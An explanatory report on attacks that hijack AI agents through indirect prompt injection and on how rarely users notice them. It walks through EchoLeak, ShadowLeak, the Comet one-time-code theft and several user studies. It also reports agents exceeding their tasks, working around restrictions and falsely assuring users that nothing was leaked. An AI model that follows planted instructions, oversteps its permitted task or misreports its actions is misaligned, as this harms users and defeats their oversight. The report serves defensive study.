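# How users can notice, approve and detect what a hijacked AI agent does in their name

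## What is an agent-mediated attack?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, through software tools or a web browser, to complete a user's task. People use agents to sort e-mail, compare suppliers and fill in forms, often inside accounts they already hold. In an agent-mediated attack, the attacker puts instructions in something the victim's agent will read, such as a web page or a message, and the agent follows them with whatever access the victim gave it. The attacker needs no password and doesn't have to contact the victim, so most of the signs people have learned to look for in a fraudulent e-mail are absent.

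### The agent's loop and the user's authority

*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) describes the loop in which a browser agent runs. The surrounding software converts the current page into a form the model can process. The model returns one or more actions: open an address, click, type, finish. The software carries them out in the browser and sends the model the next page. The user gives the task once, at the start. After that, most of the new text the model receives comes from pages other people wrote. An agent that works through tools follows the same cycle, with e-mails, files or search results in place of pages.

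Hijacking an agent matters mainly because the agent has the user's access to other services. It can get this access through a signed-in session or an access token. When a person signs in to a website, the site stores a small piece of data, called a cookie, in the browser. The browser sends the cookie with each later request so that the person doesn't have to sign in again, and an agent working in that browser sends the same cookie. An access token is a digital key that lets a program use an account within set limits, without the password. A user who connects an agent to a mailbox or calendar usually gives it one of these tokens. Sessions and tokens are both credentials, which are anything that proves a right of access, and a service that receives a valid credential treats the request as legitimate.

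Browsers have long prevented a script on one site from reading the pages of another. Hossen points out that an agent routinely crosses this barrier, because it reads a page on one site and then acts on a different one.

### Indirect prompt injection

These attacks use indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in content that an agent reads and the agent follows them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model may treat that line as one of its instructions. The injection is indirect because the candidate never had access to the system.

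SQL injection is an older attack that looks similar. An attacker types database commands into an ordinary form field, and the database runs them. Engineers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the contents of the field so that the database doesn't run the contents as a command. Language models have no such separation. The developer's instructions, the user's task and the text of the page all reach the model as one sequence, and the model processes all of it in the same way, by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers can train a model to give priority to the user's instructions, mark outside text as data, or run filters over it. These measures make a successful attack less likely, but David C objects that they impose a distinction that doesn't exist in the underlying technology.

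Even perfectly separating instructions from data might not be enough to prevent these attacks. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) describes an e-mail that asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. No rule about instructions in data can establish whether that statement is true. An agent can't disregard all such statements without failing to act on genuine approvals, but believing them lets anyone who can write a plausible sentence deceive it.

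They also tested two filters that Meta built to spot injections, using 8,400 e-mails, half of which claimed an authority the user had not given. The filters scored 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test was slightly harsh because the filters received only the e-mail, without the user's request. But filters that examine only the incoming text are a common defence, and these e-mails contained none of the wording they are built to detect.

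### How often attacks succeed

Developers publish prompt injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, and attack success rates have dropped quickly. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, where attackers succeeded on 0.2% of single attempts and within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases. The rates for the preceding model, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded in 16.5% of cases against Muse Spark, the best model from any other company, and in 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. For agents working in a browser, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded across 129 scenarios when the model ran inside Anthropic's own software with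 its safeguards.

Two later cards continue the trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, but adds that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI reported on 7 October that GPT-6 Sol had robustness scores, where higher is better, of 97.13% against indirect injection and 99.99% against direct injection. Newer models have followed, including the one in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) of 17 November, so these figures describe the summer and early autumn of 2026.

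Each of these numbers depends on the safeguards, the attacker and the number of tries as well as the model, and companies choose different combinations. VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 that attacks on its browser agent succeeded on 31.5% of attempts with the safeguards off and 0.5% with them on. On Gray Swan's benchmark, single attempts against the same model succeeded 0.5% of the time. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, the links between a model and outside services. A reader therefore learns very little about which agent is safer by comparing a robustness score of 97.13% with an attack success rate of 2.0%.

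The number of tries matters for another reason. Somebody who posts planted text where many agents will read it does not need good odds on each one. At 0.2%, ten thousand readings would produce about twenty hijacked agents. (Real attackers may be clumsier than the ones in benchmarks, so this is an illustration and no forecast.)

An attack's success also depends on the attacker's skill. Fewer than 1% of a fixed set of attacks had worked against one e-mail assistant. When Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian let an automated attacker revise its claims about who had authorised what, it succeeded against the same assistant 96.7% of the time. OpenAI has trained its own automated attacker to find injections, for internal use. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that it succeeded against GPT-5.1 on 84% of scenarios outside its training set, while human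 testers succeeded on a small share. After practice in simulation, it also manipulated an AI agent running a real vending machine in OpenAI's office into cutting a price to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order. OpenAI trains its models on these attacks, and its newest model at that time scored above 97% on several indirect-injection benchmarks. However, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) acknowledges that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so high scores on them may not show how well a model would resist a new attacker.

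### Whether anyone can eliminate the problem

It seems premature to suggest, as The Decoder's headline does, that Opus 5 may have solved the browser version. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of everything an agent might meet, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 2%, and attackers do not choose their scenarios at random.

OpenAI took the opposite view in December 2025. It said prompt injection was unlikely ever to be completely eliminated and compared it to scams and social engineering, Fox News reported. That month, David C wrote for the NCSC that there is a good chance nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way engineers fixed SQL injection. He advises reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks, and keeping language models out of systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. Both statements are older than the Opus 5 results, but David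 C's argument rests on how language models process text, which a lower failure rate does not change.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give what they call an informal argument that no fixed policy can be perfect. For any action that a policy blocks, an attacker can supply a false context in which the action would be appropriate. If the defender tightens the policy to reject that context, the agent will also refuse when the context is genuine. The agent has no evidence, when it decides, to tell a false context from a genuine one. This argument does not show that failure rates must stay high, and it leaves room for evidence from outside the conversation, such as a question to the user or a check at the service that receives the request.

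### The confused deputy

Computer security experts had a name for this kind of failure long before language models. A confused deputy is a program that uses one party's authority on a target chosen by another party. In the original example, from the programmer Norm Hardy, a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run) had permission to write to a billing file. It also let its users name a file for output. A user who had no right to access the billing file named it as the output file, and the compiler overwrote it without checking the user's permission.

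Hossen applies the same structure to a browser agent. The agent gets its authority from the user's session, as the compiler did from its write permission, and gets its target from the page it is reading. In his experiments, agents approved an outside program's access to the user's account when their task was only to produce a summary.

Cross-site request forgery is an earlier example of a confused deputy problem on the web. One website causes a visitor's browser to send a request to another site, with the visitor's cookies attached. The receiving site's standard defence is to check that the request came from its own form. Hossen observes that this check does not stop a hijacked agent, because the agent opens the genuine form and submits it.

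A more general defense is to require that whoever names the target of an action also has the right to act on it. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and doubts that they can be made to follow such a rule themselves. He prefers limits enforced by ordinary software around the model. One simple limit, which he takes from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is to reduce a model's privileges to those of the party whose text it is processing. An agent reading a stranger's web page could then do only what the stranger could do. This would stop many attacks, but it would also prevent much of what people want agents for, since they often want an agent to read a page and then act on it in their own accounts.

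### One case from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, Ruth, who runs a small furniture shop, asks her agent to summarise a supplier's page about new delivery terms, then goes to serve a customer. Her browser is signed in to the shop's accounting service. An attacker has added text to the supplier's page that presents changing Ruth's invoice settings as part of the task.

The agent reads the terms and the added text, opens the accounting service, and goes to the settings. Ruth could first notice something wrong here, because the settings page has nothing to do with deliveries, but she is at the till and not watching.

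The agent enters an address the attacker controls in place of the one that receives copies of Ruth's invoices. The agent's software could ask Ruth to confirm the change before it presses "Save", but it doesn't because nobody has marked that setting as sensitive. The accounting service receives the request in a valid session and saves the new address.

Then the agent returns to the supplier's page and writes a good, accurate summary, but doesn't mention the change to the invoice address. A mention would have given Ruth another chance to notice, provided she read that far. The accounting service could still alert her afterwards by sending a message to her old address or listing the change in an activity log. She might see the message that evening, or she might never see it if the same agent also sorts her mail.

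### Noticing, consenting, authorising, detecting

Four things can go right or wrong in a case like Ruth's, and everyday speech does not distinguish them. A user notices an action by becoming aware of it, either while it happens or from the agent's own report. The user consents to an action by agreeing to it, either through the task itself or by answering a confirmation, which is a question about one proposed action, before the action runs. Technical authorisation happens when the service checks the credential sent with the request and lets the request through. Detection happens later, when the user, the service or monitoring software establishes that misuse took place.

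The accounting service authorised the change to Ruth's settings. She did not consent to it or notice it, and detection now depends on one e-mail. In other cases, a user may click "yes" without noticing what the question was about, and it is debatable whether that counts as consent. A user can also notice an action too late to stop it. Computers record technical authorisation more dependably than consent, noticing or detection, and it is easy to mistake for consent. The accounting service's log would show that Ruth's account changed the address, and any dispute over who was responsible would probably start from that record.

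### Agents that go wrong without an attacker

A hijacked agent follows an attacker's instructions, either instead of the user's task or alongside it, as Ruth's agent did. Agents also do unwanted things with no attacker involved. They may make a mistake, such as messaging the wrong one of two people with the same name, or exceed their task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic describes these as unintended model behaviour and says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

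The two can look identical to the user. In one of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiments, the user asked only for a summary of some e-mails, but the model also had a tool for sending replies. Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, replied to 54.0% of the e-mails that falsely claimed authority and 49.8% of those that merely invited a response. A version with extra training against injection replied to more of both, 88.2% and 85.1%. In this experiment, training the model to resist injected commands did not keep it within its task.

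What the user should do next still depends on whether the agent made a mistake or was hijacked. If Ruth's agent had made a mistake, she could just correct the address. After a hijack, the planted text is still on the supplier's page, the attacker can try again, and everything else the agent did in that session becomes suspect. Telling the two apart requires a record of where the instruction to change the address came from, which is called provenance. The accounting service's log doesn't contain this record because it shows only a valid session.

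## Why do the usual warning signs fail to appear?

An ordinary online scam needs the victim to do something, such as open an email, follow a link or type a password. Most warnings appear when the victim is about to do one of these things. Ruth did none of them, because her agent did the reading and clicking.

### What happens to each warning

Users who let an agent read a page for them can miss the signs of even an old-fashioned scam. In *Scamlexity*, the security company Guardio describes trying such scams on Comet, a Perplexity browser with an agent that can click, fill in forms and buy things. The researchers built a fake Walmart shop, opened it and told Comet to buy an Apple Watch. Sometimes Comet refused or left the checkout to the user. In other runs it filled in the saved address and card details and completed the purchase without asking. The shop had an obviously wrong logo and web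 address, according to Engadget's *AI browsers may be the best thing that ever happened to scammers*. Google Safe Browsing, which warns people about known dangerous sites, was active in Comet but didn't block the page.

The researchers also sent an e-mail that claimed to be from an investment manager at Wells Fargo. It came from a new ProtonMail address and linked to a real phishing page that had been online for several days without Safe Browsing flagging it. Comet listed the message as a to-do item from the bank, opened the link and prompted the user to log in. Engadget reported that Comet entered the username and password itself, but Guardio says that it asked the user for them and helped to fill in the form. The user reached the page on their own software's recommendation, without having seen the sender or the link.

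Neither scam contained instructions for an agent, so Comet was fooled in these tests without being hijacked. Guardio, which sells protection against scams, doesn't report how many runs went wrong, so the tests show that these failures happen but not how often.

The table applies the same reasoning to other warnings. The row on one-time codes draws on an attack against Comet that Chaikin and Sahib demonstrated in *Agentic Browser Security*. Neither team tested new-device alerts or bank messages, so those rows are inferred from how such alerts usually work.

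| Warning | Who normally sees it | What happens when an agent reads or acts |
|---|---|---|
| Odd sender | The person reading the e-mail | The agent reads the message. The user may see only a summary or a to-do item. |
| Wrong web address | The person about to follow a link, or looking at the address bar | The agent follows the link, and the user has little reason to check it. If the attacker planted text on a genuine site, the address is correct. |
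| Unexpected login page | The person who has to type a password | The agent may present a fake page as genuine. In a valid session there is usually no login page at all. |
| Browser warning | The person whose browser blocks a site or reports a certificate error | The browser can still block known dangerous sites, but new ones may get through, and planted text on a genuine site gives it nothing to block. An agent might also click past a certificate error. |
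| New-device alert | The account holder, after a sign-in from an unfamiliar device | An agent working in the user's own browser makes no new sign-in. One that signs in from a company's servers may still trigger the alert. |
| One-time code | The account holder, by e-mail or phone | An agent with access to the mailbox can read a code that arrives there. It can't read one on a separate phone unless the user passes it on. |
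| Bank message | The account holder, usually after a payment | The bank can still send it, because the payment itself triggers it. The message may look normal if the user was expecting a purchase, and a theft of e-mails doesn't trigger one. |

An agent may also detect a warning sign without this helping the user. The Hacker News (2026) reported in March that Comet exchanged a running commentary with Perplexity's servers, including which signals it considered suspicious. Guardio intercepted this commentary and used it to refine a phishing scam, which Comet fell for in under four minutes.

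### Instructions that people can't see or wouldn't question

Planted instructions often escape notice because people and agents receive different versions of the same page. A person sees what the browser displays, while an agent may receive the underlying text, including white text on a white background or comments in the page's code. Instructions can also be hidden from the user when an agent works from pictures of the page. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes instructions in images that a person can't make out.

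Attackers don't always need to hide their injections. *Mind the Web* (2025) describes injections written to look like helpful details of the user's own task, and reports that they were highly effective. Someone who saw one on a page might not notice anything wrong.

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions by retrieving relevant e-mails and files from their organisation. Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that an attacker could send an employee an e-mail from any address, worded as if its instructions were for the human reader. The e-mail never mentioned AI, and Microsoft's injection filter let it through. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the e-mail, follow its instructions and send private data to the attacker. Security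 researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim doesn't have to open or click anything.

The employee could have seen the e-mail in the inbox, but would have had to recognise a dull workplace message as an attack on Copilot. Copilot's answer might also have listed the e-mail among its sources, but the attacker could get Copilot to leave it out. As far as Ravia's team at Aim Labs knew, neither users nor administrators could have prevented the attack.

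Aim Labs contacted Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft said that no attacker had exploited the flaw and that users didn't need to do anything, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, credits the private disclosure with preventing harm.

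Other flaws that could disclose information from Copilot have followed, including CVE-2026-42824, which Microsoft says it has fully mitigated, and the one covered in Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*. Neither required customers to act, so most users probably never heard about the flaws or the fixes.

### The user is somewhere else

Even a visible trace gives no warning if nobody is looking at the screen. Deep Research, a mode of OpenAI's ChatGPT, works alone for five to thirty minutes and then delivers a report. Few people would watch for half an hour, since they handed over the work to free themselves for something else.

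Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on this mode. A user connects Deep Research to Gmail and asks for a report based on the day's e-mails. One e-mail is from an attacker and contains possibly invisible instructions. The agent reads it with the rest, takes an employee's name and address from a different e-mail, and sends them to the attacker's server. After some failed attempts, Radware found a version that worked every time in repeated tests.

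In ShadowLeak, ChatGPT displayed nothing when the data left, so even a user who was watching would have seen very little. The data went out from OpenAI's servers, so nothing suspicious passed through the computers or network of the user's company. In EchoLeak, the user's browser had sent the data out as it displayed Copilot's answer, which gave a company monitoring its equipment at least some chance of spotting it. The only remaining sign in ShadowLeak was the attacker's e-mail in the inbox, which looked innocent to anyone who opened it.

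Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. Radware says OpenAI fixed it in early August without saying so, then acknowledged it and marked it resolved on 3 September. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Targeted in Server-Side Data Theft Attack* also reported the fix.

In ShadowLeak, the user started the task, but Gavish (2026) warns in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that some injections may work without any direct input from the user. For example, an assistant that sorts new mail automatically could read an attacker's message while the user is asleep.

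### The service sees a genuine session

The attack on Comet by Chaikin and Sahib, who work for the rival browser company Brave, shows why the online services involved raised no alarm. A user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page where one comment hid instructions behind a spoiler tag, which conceals text until the reader clicks on it. Comet looked up the user's e-mail address in their Perplexity account and requested a one-time login code. It then opened Gmail, where the user was already signed in, read the code, and posted the address and the code in a public reply to the comment. Anyone who read the reply in time could have taken over the Perplexity account.

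None of the services had an obvious reason to flag the activity. Perplexity sent the code to the right mailbox, Gmail showed a message to a browser that was already signed in, and Reddit received a comment from a member's account. A one-time code sent by e-mail is supposed to prove that whoever is logging in can read the account holder's mail. Comet could read that mail, so the code didn't show that the user wanted to log in.

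This attack left more evidence than EchoLeak or ShadowLeak. The user could have found a login code they hadn't requested in their mailbox and a strange reply under their name on Reddit. The agent's activity may also have been visible. Willison (2025), writing about Brave's later demonstrations, reproduces status lines in which an agent reported opening Gmail to check a recent e-mail. An attentive user might have wondered why the agent needed Gmail to summarise a web page.

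The repair was messier than the other two. Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025. Perplexity made a first fix two days later, but Brave found it incomplete. On 13 August the flaw appeared to be patched. Brave published the details on 20 August, then tested again, found that Perplexity still hadn't fully mitigated this kind of attack, and reported it again. Willison said in October that it was unclear whether the affected companies had fixed the bugs described in Brave's follow-up post. *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, on Sahib's own website, says that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in its ChatGPT Atlas browser.

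A service could treat agents more cautiously if it knew which requests came from them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) notes that Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. If an agent doesn't identify itself and a shop or bank has no logs that separate its actions from the account holder's, the shop or bank has to guess from behaviour which of them is clicking.

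### The agent finishes the task anyway

People tend to check whether they got what they asked for, so an attack that doesn't disrupt the task passes that check. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, call it "stealthy parasitism" when the attacker achieves their aim and the agent still completes the user's task.

They measured it on a working copy of an online shop, with no real customers or money. They planted instructions where an ordinary seller or reviewer could put them, such as in product reviews. Two agent programs, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, then carried out shopping tasks, and each was tested with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash. They also used GPT-5 to judge whether each attack had succeeded and whether it had materially disrupted the user's task. Its judgments matched those of human annotators about 90% of the time.

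Across the four combinations, indirect attacks succeeded in 42% to 69% of runs. Some were aimed at sellers or at the shop itself. Attacks on the user, which included unwanted purchases, changes to orders and leaks of personal data, had these results:

| Agent | Attack succeeded | Task disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| NanoBrowser | 49.54% | 18.52% |
| BrowserUse | 50.46% | 18.75% |

These figures give a minimum rate of stealthy parasitism. Even if every disrupted run was also a successful attack, the attack succeeded without disturbing the task in about 31% of runs with each agent (49.54 minus 18.52, and 50.46 minus 18.75). That is more than three in five of the successful attacks on users. The true share may be higher, because the attack probably failed in some of the disrupted runs.

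Attacks were hardest to tell from normal work when the attacker's aim resembled the user's. When the planted text promoted a product from the category the user was shopping in, NanoBrowser bought it in 79% of runs, and the task went wrong in only 8%. The attack succeeded in 28% of runs when the product came from a different category, presumably because an agent already buying coffee is easier to steer to another coffee than to an unrelated product. The most successful attacks therefore produced results closest to what the user expected.

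Wang and colleagues did not test whether people would notice. A user who looks at the order confirmation might well spot the wrong brand, even though the purchase counts as a completed task. They also studied only one shop, tested no defences, and used models from 2025 that are easier to hijack than the newest ones. But better agents could make this problem worse. When the researchers started BrowserUse at the planted text instead of on the shop's home page, the success rate of the same type of attack rose from 71% to 97%, apparently because the agent no longer failed on the way there. A more capable agent would reach the planted text more often and would presumably be better at finishing the user's task afterwards.

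The agent's final message is not a reliable check either. *AgentTell* (2026) studied agents that learned something private on one website and then revealed it through their actions on another, although the user had forbidden this and the task did not require it. In 34.5% of the sessions with a leak, the agent's final message assured the user that it had disclosed no personal or account information. In 18.1% of all sessions, the agent wrote a note in its memory that it must not share the information, but it still revealed the information in 56.7% of those sessions. These agents gave false assurances even though no attacker was involved, and a hijacked agent seems unlikely to be more reliable.

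### What attackers have put on public pages

Security researchers demonstrated EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and the Comet attack, and named no victims in their disclosures. *AI threats in the wild*, a survey Google published on 23 April 2026, looked for attempts by other people in Common Crawl, an archive that copies two to three billion web pages a month. Google searched for phrases typical of prompt injection, used its Gemini model to classify the results, and had people check what remained. Most of the initial matches were harmless, often articles and research papers about prompt injection.

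Much of the rest was mischief or marketing. Some site owners tried to change an assistant's tone of voice, get it to recommend their business, or keep AI agents away. One page was designed to trap agents by sending them to text that never finished loading. A few injections were meant to steal data, and a few sites contained commands to delete the files on a user's computer. Google thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work, and saw no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

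Google examined pages and found that malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It doesn't give the underlying counts, so this could be a modest rise from a low base. Google also didn't observe agents reading the pages or trace what happened to users, so the survey can't show whether any of these injections caused harm.

A search of Common Crawl can't show that harm is rare, either. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, so the search could easily miss a comment like the one in the Comet attack and would certainly miss private e-mails like those in EchoLeak and ShadowLeak. A search for typical phrases also misses text written to look like ordinary business. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) adds 3,346 page snapshots from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, because Common Crawl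 can miss servers that no other page links to. Reports from victims would help fill the gap, but victims have to notice something wrong before they can report it.

### Signs that still appear

Some attacks are easy to notice. Attacks on Wang and colleagues' least stable combination, BrowserUse with Gemini 2.5 Flash, disrupted the user's task in 45% of runs, and in 29% the agent behaved erratically, such as by repeating the same steps in a loop. When the goal of the shopping attack was unrelated to buying anything, NanoBrowser's task went wrong in 49% of runs. A user who came back to a half-finished order would know that something had happened, but might blame it on an unreliable agent.

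Services still send alerts, and an attacker who changes a password or moves money through an agent may trigger the same alert as one who does it by hand. These alerts are most useful on a device the agent can't reach, because an agent that sorts the user's mail could hide an emailed alert. An attacker who only reads the user's mail may not trigger any alert, because reading mail in a valid session is normal use.

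## How often do people notice that their agent has been hijacked?

A warning sign helps only if the user sees it and takes it seriously. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how often that happens. The researchers gave 303 people agents that had already gone wrong, mostly through planted instructions, and asked afterwards whether anything had seemed odd. People said no for about six in seven tasks.

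### The HAT-Lab experiment

The experiment ran on HAT-Lab, a platform that Li and colleagues built to imitate everyday work with an agent. Each participant had a role and a goal, such as choosing the best job candidate, and an agent with the necessary files or a working mailbox. Participants were told at the start to concentrate on the task, but not what the study was about. The nine scenarios were divided into three fixed sets of three, and each participant did one set.

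Five scenarios used indirect prompt injection. In one, a hidden layer in a CV inflated a candidate's qualifications. In another, hidden text in a depression questionnaire made the agent report a dangerously high score for a patient who wasn't severely depressed. The other four corrupted the agent's memory or tools, making it, for example, recommend a malicious software package or mention the user's heart surgery in a flight booking. In the e-mail scenario, which was closest to the thefts security researchers have demonstrated, one message made the agent collect personal details from other e-mails, send them to the attacker, and delete both the request and its own reply.

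The agents ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The attacks had worked in 98.9% of trial runs, so nearly every participant faced three successful attacks. The participants were well educated and used to AI. About half used it every day, 39% worked in IT or another technical field, and three-quarters said they often or always checked its output.

Each person saw one of three warnings. A static disclaimer appeared once, at the start. A persistent reminder put a small icon and a warning beside every answer. An interrupting alert stopped the work when the agent produced suspicious output, and the person had to acknowledge it before continuing. There was no group without a warning, but only 24% of people noticed the static disclaimer, so that group's behavior is close to what people do with no warning.

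For each task, a questionnaire then asked whether the person had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output. The table gives the share who answered "yes" or "unsure".

| Warning | Everyone | Technical experts | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static disclaimer | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Persistent reminder | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Interrupting alert | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

The overall figure was 14.1%. Far fewer people could describe what the attack had done. They did so correctly in 2.7% of cases with the static disclaimer and in 17.2% with the interrupting alert.

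### What the percentages measure

Li and colleagues present these figures as shares of participants, but the arithmetic works only if they are shares of tasks. The results tables list 183 people in the static group, and no whole number of people out of 183 comes to 8.6%. Those people did 549 tasks, though, and 47 out of 549 is 8.6%. In another table, 85 participants (28%) are recorded as perceiving an attack, presumably in at least one of their three tasks. The result is therefore a little less bleak than the paper's abstract suggests, although participants still missed most attacks.

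The group sizes are harder to explain, because the description of the method gives 101, 103 and 99 people for the disclaimer, the reminder and the alert, while the results tables give 183, 60 and 60. With groups of equal size, the same rates would produce an overall figure of about 18%. The discrepancy also weakens the comparison between warnings, because random assignment makes it fair only if people stay in their assigned groups. If less attentive people ended up in the disclaimer group, the disclaimer would look worse than it is. If the tables are right, the reminder and the alert both beat the disclaimer by more than chance would easily explain. The gap between 20% and 25% is too small to show that the alert works better than the reminder.

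The study counted people as noticing an attack even if they answered "unsure" or complained about something unrelated to it. In the tasks where people reported something odd, they described the attack correctly only about a third of the time with the static disclaimer and about two-thirds of the time with the alert.

Every scenario contained an attack, so the experiment couldn't measure false alarms. If people also find something odd in 8.6% of tasks where the agent works properly, their answers under the static disclaimer don't help distinguish attacks from normal tasks. Even a lower rate could cause trouble in everyday use. If one task in a thousand involved a hijacked agent and users were suspicious of 5% of ordinary tasks, they would have about fifty false suspicions for every real attack, and would probably miss the attack anyway.

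The questionnaire may also have pushed the figures up. In the published sample, the question about anything unusual comes just before one that describes the manipulation. Anyone who had read that description for one scenario had a reason to answer differently about the next.

The interrupting alert also needs something to trigger it. Li and colleagues planted the attacks themselves and report no error rate for whatever set off the alert. A real product would need a detector, and the two filters that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested did no better than chance, or barely better, on e-mails that falsely claimed authority. A detector that did recognise an attack could often block it without the user's help. The 25% is therefore best read as how often people notice a problem that software has already found, and it is surprisingly low.

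### Which attacks people noticed

The alert helped much more in some scenarios than in others.

| Scenario | What the attack did | Noticed with static disclaimer | Noticed with interrupting alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover letter | Put an odd spelling in the letter | 6.3% | 40% |
| Web search | Made the agent invent citations | 9.8% | 50% |
| Travel | Added $10 to a competitor's fare | 7.9% | 15% |
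| E-mail | Sent out personal details and deleted the evidence | 9.3% | 15% |

Li and colleagues attribute this to the effort of checking. A person who stops to look can see a strange spelling at once, but has to compare prices elsewhere to find out that a fare is wrong. That seems right for the travel scenario, but in the e-mail scenario the agent had also deleted most of what the user could have checked. Only about 20 people saw the alert in each scenario, so 15% means three people, and all the figures in the last column are rough.

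People rated the attack on the medical report as the most dangerous, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed it in only 7.3% of cases. The paper calls this a gap between awareness and action. But if the medical questionnaire followed the published sample, people rated the attack after reading what it had done. Their ratings would then show only that they understood the danger after it was explained, not that they were aware of it during the task.

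### Experts and others

Under all three warnings, technical experts noticed the hijacking slightly less often than other participants. Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox" and suggest that experts judge the quality of the agent's work but assume it is working honestly. In the scenario with the malicious software package, IT professionals never noticed anything, while others did in 8.1% of cases.

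The idea that technical expertise makes people less likely to notice a hijacking is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Across the three groups combined, experts noticed something in about 12% of tasks and others in about 15%, a difference that could easily be chance. The result for education was stronger. People with a master's degree or doctorate noticed something in 4.6% of tasks, compared with 10.7% for everyone else. It is safer to conclude only that technical expertise gave no visible protection.

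Low trust seemed to help more. People who had little trust in the agent's output noticed something in 23.2% of tasks, compared with 7.0% for those who trusted it more. However, they rated their trust after the task, so noticing a problem may have lowered it.

### When a warning increases trust

People who missed an attack often reported trusting AI systems more after the study than before it. The increase tended to be larger among those who had seen the reminder or the alert. One IT professional said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". People apparently took the warnings as a sign that the system was carefully built and would alert them if anything went wrong.

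This could make a weak warning worse than none. If Ruth's agent shows a small shield beside every answer, she may check less, even though the shield would still appear if someone had hijacked the agent. Li and colleagues relied on people's own reports of their trust and didn't test whether those people went on to check less.

Over 90% of the people who noticed an attack under the reminder or the alert said they would be more cautious in future, though this too is a stated intention.

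### When people do the task themselves

*The Obvious Invisible Threat* (2025) provides indirect evidence that many users wouldn't catch these attacks even if they looked at the same pages as the agent. Chen, Ma and colleagues took 39 tasks from 19 real websites, including airlines and health services, and made six malicious versions of each, 234 pages in all. Six agents worked through every page, and 39 people did six tasks each by hand, using an invented person's details.

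One version used an attack the researchers call fine-print injection. Before the user could finish, a privacy policy popped up containing malicious instructions and a false justification for collecting sensitive data. Of the 39 people, 38 accepted the policy, and 35 then entered information the task didn't call for. The attack worked in 74% of attempts against an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 18% against Operator, a cautious browser agent from OpenAI. Because of its caution, Operator completed only about half of these tasks, or fewer, in every version.

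People and agents presumably failed for different reasons. The agents read the whole policy and followed it, while people are used to accepting such policies unread. A user supervising an agent would probably have accepted the policy too.

People also did badly with more obvious requests. When a page asked for something irrelevant, such as a credit score to look up a flight, 74% of people supplied it. The results for pre-selected paid subscriptions are unclear. The paper's text reports that 35.9% of people left the subscription on and concludes that people are warier than agents, but the results table lists 76.9%, about the same as Operator.

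These rates may exaggerate how careless people are. The personal details were fictional, and participants had to finish each task and upload a log file before starting the next. This made it impractical to leave a suspicious website, which is often the best response. Nobody supervised an agent, so the study can't show how well supervision works.

Chen and colleagues also asked people, before and after each task, how willing they would be to give it to an agent. Their answers didn't change significantly for any of the six attacks. One likely reason is that many people never realised the pages were malicious.

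### Watching an agent work

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 22 people did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing an agent called Operator. Each of the 16 websites built for the study contained one dark pattern, which is a design that manipulates people, such as a box ticked in advance or a confusingly worded question. To oversee Operator, participants watched a recording of it at work. They could pause the recording, let it continue to show approval, or skip it to show disagreement.

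People avoided more of the dark patterns when overseeing the agent than when working alone. The published rates average 85% and 72%, respectively. According to the paper, people did better when overseeing on 14 of the 16 patterns, but its table shows that they did better on 10, tied at 100% on four, and did worse on two.

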